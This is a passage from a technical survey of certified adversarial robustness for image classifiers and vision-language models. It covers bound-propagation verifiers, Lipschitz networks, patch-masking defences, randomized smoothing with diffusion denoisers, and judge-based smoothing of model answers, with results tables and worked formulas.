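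This barrier applies to one family of methods, and there are ways past it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time, and its fast version proved robustness in more cases than the best possible triangle-based method on standard test networks. Another way is to split the problem into $x\le 0$ and $x\ge 0$. Each ReLU is then a straight line in both cases, and the verifier obtains exactly 0 in each. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the strongest tools now combine linear bounds with this splitting, known as branch and bound, on graphics processors. However, each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential again.

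### Certified training

Developers can also train the network so that even crude bounds suffice. Certified training computes bounds for each training image and adjusts the weights to raise the lowest possible score of the correct class relative to the highest possible scores of the others. This favours weights that keep the bounds narrow from layer to layer.

The restriction tends to reduce clean accuracy, because a network can be robust without being easy to prove robust. In the example above, subtracting two copies of a feature is harmless, but certified training would penalise it because it produces a wide interval. The network must then represent the same information in other ways, some of which will be less accurate.

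Kaulen and colleagues describe two small vision transformers designed with verification in mind. Both underwent adversarial training, and one also had a small interval-bound term in its objective. They classify 59.8 and 62.2 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 93.8 per cent for the ordinarily trained network of Yang and colleagues. Part of the difference must come from their tiny size, so these figures do not isolate the accuracy lost to provability.

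### How large the verified networks are

The 2025 competition gives a good picture of what general-purpose verifiers can handle. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

| Network | Parameters | Task | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision avoidance | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | CIFAR-10 | 125 | 0 | 200 |
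| Residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| Residual network | 3.6 million | TinyImageNet | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | ImageNet | 17 | 1 | 18 |

These counts are not certified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the transformer test, and it left out images that a basic method could already certify and images with a known attack. The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks because some of its 18 cases allow a change to only one pixel, though others allow changes to all 150,528 values.

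The transformer result matters most for vision-language models, whose encoders and language models are usually transformers. The transformers tested had two or three layers, and the ℓ∞ budget was 1/255. Even so, the best tool left 75 of the 200 cases undecided within the limit of 100 seconds per case. Gemma 3's vision encoder is more than 5,000 times larger than these networks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a seventh competition for July 2026, but one more year of progress is unlikely to close this gap.

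A computed proof also depends on the program that computes it being correct. In one set of 50 problems in the 2025 competition, every problem had a hidden counterexample, yet NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and another tool, CORA, for 18. Because of rounding, the organisers also found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV claimed 190 proofs out of 200, but 19 of those claims counted as wrong when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth. An operator who relies on certificates should therefore want proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

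### Networks with a cap on sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant, which Bubeck and Sellke used to measure robustness, also offers a much cheaper certificate. Suppose a classifier's list of scores can move by at most $L$ times the ℓ2 change in the image. Let $M$ be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The attacker closes this gap fastest by lowering one score and raising the other equally. Each then moves by at most $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$, so the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

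$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $L=1$ and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Because $L$ is fixed in advance, one ordinary run of the network gives both the answer and the certificate.

The method needs a good upper bound on $L$. Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound. For an ordinary network, this product can be far larger than $L$. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give an example with 110 linear layers, where the true constant is about 235 and the product is about $10^{10}$. The resulting radius would be about 40 million times too small.

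Designers avoid this by using orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve the ℓ2 length of any change. The layer that turned $(a,b)$ into $\big(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\big)$ is orthogonal. Interval bounds grew a thousandfold over 20 of these layers, but each layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so the product of all 20 constants is also 1.

Orthogonal layers have taken a lot of compute to train, which kept most such networks below about 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached 2 billion. Its training method moves each weight matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, using an approximation that takes little compute and is accurate for small steps, and occasionally correcting the accumulated error. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the features by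 one position. The paper proves that, with wrap-around edges, a single-channel filter preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The network's only nonlinear step between layers takes the absolute value of some features.

The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet, on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget.

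| Network | Parameters | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

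Scale clearly helps at the larger budget. At the smaller budget, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy with less than a twentieth of the parameters, although it was trained on additional images. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters adds only about one point at either budget, so scaling alone may not bring certified accuracy close to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks.

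Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget, because a larger certified radius lowers clean accuracy. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 shows the same trade-off. AOL, an older design, certifies 49.0 per cent of images at a budget of 108/255, while a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters certifies 43.3 per cent. But AOL's clean accuracy is 71.6 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for LipNeXt.

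These budgets are small. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. A budget of 1 changes each value by less than one step.

LipNeXt also avoids attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens. Attention multiplies token vectors with one another, so its internal scores grow with the square of the input and it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Delattre and Cao review modified versions with a finite constant, but the known bounds on that constant grow with the number of tokens and become useless for inputs of thousands of tokens. Hu and colleagues leave training on image–text pairs to future work. A Lipschitz replacement for CLIP's encoder with comparable accuracy is therefore still some way off.

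### Masking out a patch

A printed patch needs a different kind of proof. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who changes each by its full range moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 55, far beyond any radius above. However, the patch can change only one small region of the image. PatchCleanser, a defence that *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes and extends, uses this restriction in a procedure called double masking.

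The defender chooses a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The model classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, the defender takes each mask that gave a minority answer, adds every other mask to it in turn, and has the model classify the image again. If the model gives the same minority answer under every second mask, that answer is final. If no minority answer passes this test, the majority answer is final.

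The defence provably works on an image if the model classifies the clean version correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it (the good mask) makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the model answers correctly. The defence rejects a wrong minority answer, because adding the good mask covers the patch and restores the correct answer. If the good mask gives a minority answer, the defence keeps it, because the patch stays covered under every second mask. The final answer is correct in both cases. With 36 masks, checking this condition takes 666 runs of the model, 36 for single masks and 630 for pairs. Everyday use takes 36 runs when the answers agree and more when they do not.

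PatchCURE reduces this computation by applying the masks later. Its first layers process the image only once, and each feature they compute depends on a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. A patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most $\lceil (p+r-1)/s\rceil$ features in each direction, where $r$ is the width of the receptive field and $s$ is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields. For $p=32$, $r=17$ and $s=8$, that is at most 6 features. The defender masks features instead of pixels, so only the remaining layers have to run once per mask.

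Xiang and colleagues measured the result on ImageNet for one square patch covering 2 per cent of the image, at any position and with any content. All speeds are for the same graphics card.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B, a standard vision transformer) | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, masks after all 12 attention layers | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
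| PatchCURE, masks after 6 attention layers | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks on the image | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, fast version | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| PatchGuard, an earlier fast defence | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |

Depending on the method, certification can mainly add computation or mainly reduce accuracy. With masks on the image, PatchCURE loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy but runs about 96 times slower than the undefended model. Moving the masks to after the last attention layer restores almost full speed, but PatchCURE then certifies 17.4 points fewer images. LipNeXt needs only one run per image, but its clean accuracy is nearly 27 points below ViT-B's.

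Double masking requires an estimate of the patch's size and shape, and certified accuracy falls as patches grow. It also does not protect against faint changes across the whole image, because no mask can cover them. At useful sizes, a Lipschitz certificate covers these faint changes but not patches.

### Use with a pretrained vision-language model

Bound propagation works on fixed weights, and several verification tools accept transformers, so an operator could in principle run one of these tools on an existing model. At present, the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything about a network with billions of parameters. Certified training and Lipschitz constraints require new weights and usually a new architecture. An operator who replaced only the vision encoder would also have to retrain the layers that depend on its output, and the certificate would still cover only the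 encoder's output.

A verifier can check a small classifier attached to a large frozen model. In one competition test, a language model turned sentences into vectors of 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters sorted the vectors into two classes. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. Each proof covers only a box of vectors drawn around a list of reworded sentences, so an attacker may be able to find a rewording whose vector falls outside the box. A filter on top of a frozen vision encoder would have the same weakness, since small pixel changes can greatly change the encoder's output.

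Double masking on the image itself suits a pretrained model best. The proof treats the model as a black box, so it should carry over to a whole vision-language model that chooses from a short list of answers, such as "stop" and "go", and always gives the same answer to the same input. The operator would not need access to the weights but would have to run the model dozens of times per query. PatchCURE's faster versions are not available here because they need retrained layers with small receptive fields. The certificate also requires the answer to stay the same under every pair of masks, so it will often fail for questions about small details, such as a distant traffic light or one number in a chart, where a mask may hide the only evidence. Free-form answers are also a problem because two correct descriptions of a picture seldom match word for word. Randomized smoothing also leaves the model's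 weights unchanged, but it adds random noise to the whole image instead of masking parts of it.

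## Randomized smoothing of image classifiers and vision encoders

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a small enough change to the image cannot overturn the majority. The proof uses only the vote count, so it works for models of any size and design, which makes smoothing the most practical source of certificates for large networks. However, the changes it certifies against are small compared with the usual attack budgets, and each certificate takes thousands of model runs.

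### The vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem on which most later work relies. Let $f$ be any classifier, and let η be noise drawn separately for every colour value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

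$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If $f$ gives the leading class with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer to every image within an ℓ2 distance of less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. It is 0 for $p$ = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a 90 per cent majority gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99 per cent majority gives 1.16.

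The proof treats the noisy copies of the original image as a round cloud of points centred on $x$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image moves the centre to $x+\delta$. The defender knows only that $f$ labels 90 per cent of the original cloud "stop". In the worst case, those are the points that become rarest, relative to the original cloud, after the move. Because both clouds are round and equally wide, how rare a point becomes depends only on its position along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that line and labels the side containing $x$ "stop".

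With σ = 0.5, this boundary is 0.64 from $x$. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards it, the share of "stop" votes falls from 90 to about 75 per cent. At 0.64 the share reaches 50 per cent and the majority can flip. Any other classifier that starts with 90 per cent keeps at least as large a share at each distance, so the radius of 0.64 holds for all of them.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote share alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than $R$. For any change longer than $R$, a classifier with a flat boundary can have the same vote share and still change its answer. Certifying a larger radius would need more information about the network.

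Since $f$ can be any function, the defender does not need to know its weights or architecture. The defender could smooth a proprietary model by sending it noisy images and counting how often it returns each label.

### What it costs to count the votes

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the image to find the class the network predicts most often, then a much larger fresh set to count how often it predicts that class. They use this count to calculate a lower bound on $p$ that has at most a probability α, usually 0.001, of being wrong.

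Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about the true share $p$, because $n$ copies all agree with probability $p^n$. The defender can rule out only values of $p$ for which $p^n$ is below α, so the lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. The largest radius that $n$ copies can certify is therefore $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table gives this limit for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest certified ℓ2 radius |
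|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.9999 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. The defender can also raise the noise level σ, which increases the radius proportionally as long as the classifier still gives the noisy copies the same label. But heavier noise hides more of the picture, so the classifier labels fewer copies correctly.

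Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Their classifier was a ResNet-50, which is far smaller than any current vision-language model. Delattre and Cao say certification typically requires 10,000 to 100,000 model runs per input.

Classifying an image without certifying the result takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image and reached 65 per cent accuracy. The procedure abstains when the top class's lead could be due to chance, which happened for 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. At α = 0.001, it abstains even on a unanimous vote if there are fewer than 11 copies.

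An operator could therefore measure certified accuracy on test images in advance and use the shorter vote in service. This gives an estimate of how many images are protected, but no proof for any image a user sends. A full certificate for that image would be useful even if someone had already altered it, because the original would have received the same answer if the alteration was smaller than the certified radius.

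The shorter vote also lets an attacker try to make the procedure abstain. Within the certified radius, the attacker cannot overturn the true majority but may be able to shrink it to just over half, which can be too close for the procedure to return an answer. Abstaining may be acceptable in a service that sorts photographs, but it is a problem in a self-driving car that has to identify the colour of a traffic light.

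### What a radius of 1.6 covers

A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, and the square root of that number is about 582. A change of 8/255 to every value, a common attack budget, therefore has an ℓ2 length of 582 × 8/255, or about 18.3. An ℓ2 radius of 1.60 covers a change to every value of only 1.60/582, or about 0.7/255, so a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies does not guarantee protection against a change of one brightness step (1/255) to every value.

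More copies would not close this gap in practice, because certifying a radius of 18.3 with σ = 0.5 would take roughly $10^{292}$ unanimous copies. With 10,000 copies, σ would have to be about 5.7, which is more than five times the full range from black to white. Noise that strong would obscure most of a photograph.

The certificate is more useful against changes concentrated in fewer pixels. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.0 can alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A printed patch still changes the image by far more than this.

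### Other kinds of noise and larger images

Normally distributed noise suits the ℓ2 norm, so a different kind might suit ℓ∞ better. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives the best noise shape for a given budget. For an image made of only two numbers, the changes allowed by an ℓ∞ budget form a square, and the best noise has rhombus-shaped contours. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits the 2020 paper with first observing that certified radii shrink as inputs get larger.

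Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) study noise drawn independently for each of the $d$ input values from one symmetric distribution. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, they prove that the largest ℓ∞ radius the vote can certify falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$ if σ and the vote shares stay fixed. The ℓ2 radius does not shrink this way.

Suppose a classifier adds up all $d$ values in an image and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who adds $\varepsilon$ to every value raises the total by $\varepsilon d$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each value shifts the total by only about $\sigma\sqrt d$, because positive and negative draws mostly cancel, so a change of around $\sigma/\sqrt d$ per value is enough to outweigh the noise. The choice of noise distribution makes little difference, since the sum of many independent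 draws is close to normally distributed.

For a family that includes normal, Laplace and uniform noise, Kumar and colleagues bound the ℓ∞ radius by

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt d}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{1-p_1}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{p_2}}\right),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading classes. For the 336 by 336 image, with σ = 0.5 and the vote shares that 10,000 unanimous copies establish, the bound is about 2.4/255. Normal noise already certifies 0.7/255, so no other noise in the family could improve on it by more than a factor of about 3.4. Uniform noise has a much stricter limit. If it ranges from −1 to 1, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 0.0015/255 however clear the vote is.

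These limits assume that σ stays the same as the image grows. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. When a picture is enlarged from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels, each old pixel becomes 16 new ones, and averaging those 16 cuts the noise to a quarter. The picture therefore stays as legible with four times the σ, which quadruples the certified ℓ2 radius. But the ℓ2 length of an 8/255 change to every value also quadruples, so protection against ℓ∞ attacks is no better. If the extra pixels carry necessary detail, such as small print in a chart, the heavier noise erases it.

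Researchers have also tried smoothing in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) discards features that carry little information but an attacker could exploit, and adds noise only to the rest. It also cites earlier evidence that adapting the noise to each input or direction does not avoid the problem. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality* also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces. Such methods can enlarge the certified region, but a radius of 1.60 would have to grow more than elevenfold to cover an 8/255 change at this image size.

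### Denoising the copies

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images because they saw few in training. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, but retraining a large pretrained model this way is undesirable. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a purpose-trained denoiser in front of the existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together are another function $f$. If the denoiser makes mistakes, votes go to wrong classes and the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

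Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need to train a denoiser. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise at many different levels. At level $t$, the model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ with noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$. (This $\alpha_t$ is unrelated to the error probability α.) The defender picks the level at which

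$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and has the diffusion model estimate the clean image in one step.

Image generators normally repeat the denoising step hundreds of times, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after a single step. Their explanation is that each further step adds a little new noise, and the denoiser has to estimate the lost detail. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that additional steps lower clean accuracy.

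The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noisy images | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (57) | 12 (44) |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, purpose-trained denoiser | 33 (60) | 14 (38) | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |

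At a radius of 1.0, the diffusion denoiser certifies more than twice as many images as the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which reaches 22.4 per cent. The extra images used to pretrain Carlini and colleagues' models may explain part of the difference. LipNeXt, however, needs only one run per image, and its certificate does not depend on chance. At a radius of 3.0, the diffusion denoiser no longer has an advantage. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, a specially trained classifier called DRT certifies 23.4 per cent of images at that radius.

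The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of the image. Carlini and colleagues report a running time of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, in batches of 32. A certificate takes about four hours if that is the time for one noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch, and either is too slow for a chatbot or a robot.

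Denoising leaves small errors in the image. The added noise is $\eta=\sigma u$, where $u$ has standard deviation 1. If the denoiser estimates $u$ as $\hat u$, the cleaned image is $x+\sigma(u-\hat u)$, so the same estimation error leaves a larger error in the image at higher noise levels. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that most degrades the classifier's predictions after denoising, then train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

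This training can lower accuracy at small radii. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also adapts the classifier to denoised images. With the same small network on CIFAR-10, its method raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 30.9 to 38.3 per cent, but lowers it at radius zero from 75.0 to 68.8 per cent. It also requires retraining the classifier, which Carlini and colleagues' method avoids.

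### Smoothing the features of a vision encoder

CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a list of captions, so smoothing applies to it directly. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues smoothed CLIP in 2024, using incremental smoothing and caching to speed up the process. The vectors of the noisy images do not depend on the captions, so the defender can store them and reuse them when a user supplies a new list.

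A vision-language model passes vectors to a language model instead of picking a caption. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, therefore certify the vector itself. Their smoothed encoder averages the vectors of many noisy copies of an image. To measure how far an attack moves this average, they use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

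Let $f$ now be the encoder, with outputs scaled to length 1. The defender measures how closely the vectors of noisy copies match the vector of the clean image:

$$\hat S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb E\big[\cos\big(f(x+\eta),\,f(x)\big)\big]\Big).$$

This score lies between 0 and 1 and takes the place of the vote share $p$. A change to the image of ℓ2 length ε can lower $\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, for the same reason as in the vote. If $\hat f$ is the smoothed encoder and $x'$ the attacked image, then as long as the bound is positive,

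$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),\,f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1.$$

For example, if the noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean vector, the score is 0.95. With σ = 0.5, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 cannot push the cosine below about 0.75. With a budget of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.48.

Xia and colleagues tested frozen CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP encoders with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Unmodified encoders perform poorly on noisy images, so they added a denoiser of about 10 million parameters before each encoder and a small network after it to correct its output vector. The table gives results for σ = 0.5. The average radius is the ℓ2 distance within which the cosine provably stays at 0.5 or above. The last three columns give the share of images whose cosine stayed above 0.5 under APGD, a version of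 PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Encoder | Average radius, no added module | Average radius, with module | APGD, ℓ2 budget 2 (%) | Budget 4 (%) | Budget 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 98.0 | 58.2 | 5.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 97.0 | 45.8 | 2.4 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 30.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The module helps a lot, but the radii remain small. For CLIP, the certificate covers 37.2 per cent of images at a budget of 0.5 and 0.8 per cent at 0.75, while APGD fails on nearly all of them at 2. The true limit lies somewhere in between. Hardly any vectors withstand APGD at a budget of 8, which is less than half the length of an 8/255 change to every value of a 336 by 336 image. Ordinary PGD would have made the defence look much stronger, since 79.8 per cent of CLIP's vectors withstood it at that budget.

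Two details of the experiment probably make the certified radii look somewhat larger than they would be in practice. The 2,500 test images came from the same 50 ImageNet classes as the module's training images. Xia and colleagues also describe calculating the feature radius from the estimated score, although they use a lower confidence bound for the ordinary vote. Correcting a score based on 10,000 copies with Hoeffding's inequality, at 99.9 per cent confidence, lowers it by about 0.019, which reduces a radius of 0.455 to about 0.38.

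### From a bound on features to an answer in words

These experiments certify the encoder's global embedding, a single vector that summarises the image. The language model in a typical vision-language model instead receives a separate vector for each image patch, which means 576 vectors for a 336 by 336 pixel image cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A bound on the global embedding does not limit how far any one of these patch vectors can move.

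One could apply the theorem to all 576 vectors joined into one. If they all have the same length, the cosine of the joined vector is the average of the separate cosines. An average of 0.5 would allow half the vectors to turn to a right angle while the others did not change. Even an average of 0.99 would allow five vectors to turn that far, which could be enough to change a digit in a chart.

Even a tight bound for every patch would not guarantee what the language model writes, because a small change in its input can change one token and, with it, the rest of the answer. A proof would have to show that the answer stays acceptable for every set of vectors within the bound. That requires verifying the language model itself, which is far beyond the capability of the programs that compute bounds from weights. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates may not cover open-ended text.

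The bound does lead to a certificate when a simple rule turns the vector into an answer. Suppose the system picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. Let the best caption score $a_y$ and a competitor $a_k$, and let ρ be the cosine between the two captions. The attacked image keeps the best caption ahead of this competitor if its vector has a cosine with the clean vector greater than

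$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

If the captions score 0.30 and 0.25 and have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, γ is about 0.998, so a guaranteed cosine of 0.5 is far too low to certify the choice of caption. Xia and colleagues therefore obtain weak certificates for matching photographs with captions from the COCO dataset. Without smoothing, SigLIP 2 picks a correct caption for 67.7 per cent of clean images, but with smoothing at σ = 0.25 they can certify only 16.0 per cent at a radius of 0.5.

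Certificates for classification into the 50 ImageNet classes are much stronger than the feature certificates. At a radius of 0.5, Xia and colleagues certify 72.6 per cent of images with CLIP, against 73.3 per cent for an ordinary vote. They attribute the improvement to the easier task, since only the order of the classes has to stay the same. But if 50 class vectors are spread out evenly, γ is at least 0.7, which is stricter than γ = 0.5. So most of the improvement probably comes from the classification layer they trained, whose output seems to change less under noise than the embedding does.

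Xia and colleagues tested complete vision-language models against attacks but did not certify their robustness. They put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5, used only 8 noisy copies per image with σ = 0.25, and allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255. Under the FOA attack, smoothing raised accuracy on a ten-class image task from 3.8 to 87.2 per cent and the share of correct captions from 1 to 65 per cent. It also increased the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. When the attack budget doubled to 32/255, accuracy on the ten-class task fell to 35.2 per cent.

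The attacks in these tests may have been weak. They left an average cosine of about 0.6 between attacked and clean features. In the encoder tests, by contrast, APGD with an ℓ2 budget of 16 pushed CLIP's cosine below 0.5 for more than 99 per cent of images. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 36.5 on a 336 by 336 image. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different noise levels and features, and neither budget contains the other. The LLaVA attacks also used their original configurations, which were not chosen with this defence in mind.

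The same experiments show that captioning accuracy can differ widely at similar cosine similarities. Under FOA, the smoothed LLaVA had an average cosine of 0.587 and captioned 65 per cent of images correctly. A version with an adversarially trained encoder, TeCoA, had a slightly higher cosine of 0.606 under another attack, AttackVLM, but captioned only 17 per cent correctly and gave the attacker's caption for 43 per cent. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had shifted TeCoA's features away from those the language model was trained to use. If so, an encoder could satisfy a bound on cosine similarity and the language model could still give a wrong answer.

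## Certificates for what a vision-language model says or does

Randomized smoothing counts votes, so it needs a list of possible answers, which a vision-language model that writes free text doesn't have. The model might describe one noisy copy of a picture as "a dog on a beach" and another as "a dog standing on the sand". If every wording is its own class, these count as votes for different answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, and no single wording is likely to get the majority that a certificate requires.

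In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model to sort the answers into classes before counting them. They call this model an oracle, but "judge" is a better name because it can make mistakes. The defender adds noise to the image, keeps the prompt the same and passes each answer to the judge. The smoothing theorem then applies to the vision-language model and the judge together.

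### Sorting answers into classes

For content moderation, the judge labels each answer harmful or harmless. The vote produces only a majority label, which is all the certificate covers, and the operator still has to choose an answer to show the user. The majority label can be harmless even when 40 per cent of the noisy copies get harmful answers.

For a robot, the classes are its commands. Seferis and colleagues give the example of Stretch 3, a service robot with commands such as "base-forward" and "gripper-open". If the model always outputs one of these commands, ordinary smoothing applies directly, and a simple judge can correct typing errors.

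For open questions, the judge groups answers that have the same meaning. The procedure stores the first answer and compares each later one with the answers stored so far. An answer that matches a stored one joins its group, and an answer without a match starts a new group. The group with the most answers wins the vote.

The theorem assumes fixed classes of answers, but grouping answers by meaning may not produce them. A judge might match "a dog" with "a brown dog", and "a brown dog" with "a brown terrier", but not "a dog" with "a brown terrier". The groups would then depend on which answer came first. An operator could avoid this by choosing a reference from the answers to a few initial copies, then counting how many answers to fresh copies match it.

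### When the judge is wrong

Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies whose answers really are harmless, $q$ the share that the judge labels harmless, and $e$ the judge's error rate. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction. Then $q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e$, which gives

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

With $q$ = 0.90 and $e$ = 0.05, $p$ is about 0.944. The correction raises the share because symmetric errors take more votes from the majority than they add to it. At σ = 0.5, the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.80.

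The formula needs the exact error rate, not just an upper limit. If the true rate in this example is 0.01, $p$ is only 0.908, so entering an upper limit of 0.05 would overstate $p$. Seferis and colleagues prove that $q$ is a lower bound on $p$ whenever $q$ is above one half and $e$ is below one half, so using $q$ without a correction is the cautious choice, provided the errors are symmetric.

They may well not be. A judge could easily miss harmful advice written in a polite, technical style and yet almost never object to a harmless answer. Suppose it passes a share $a$ of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. Then

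$$q=p+(1-p)a,\qquad p=\frac{q-a}{1-a},$$

and $q$ overstates $p$ unless the vote is unanimous.

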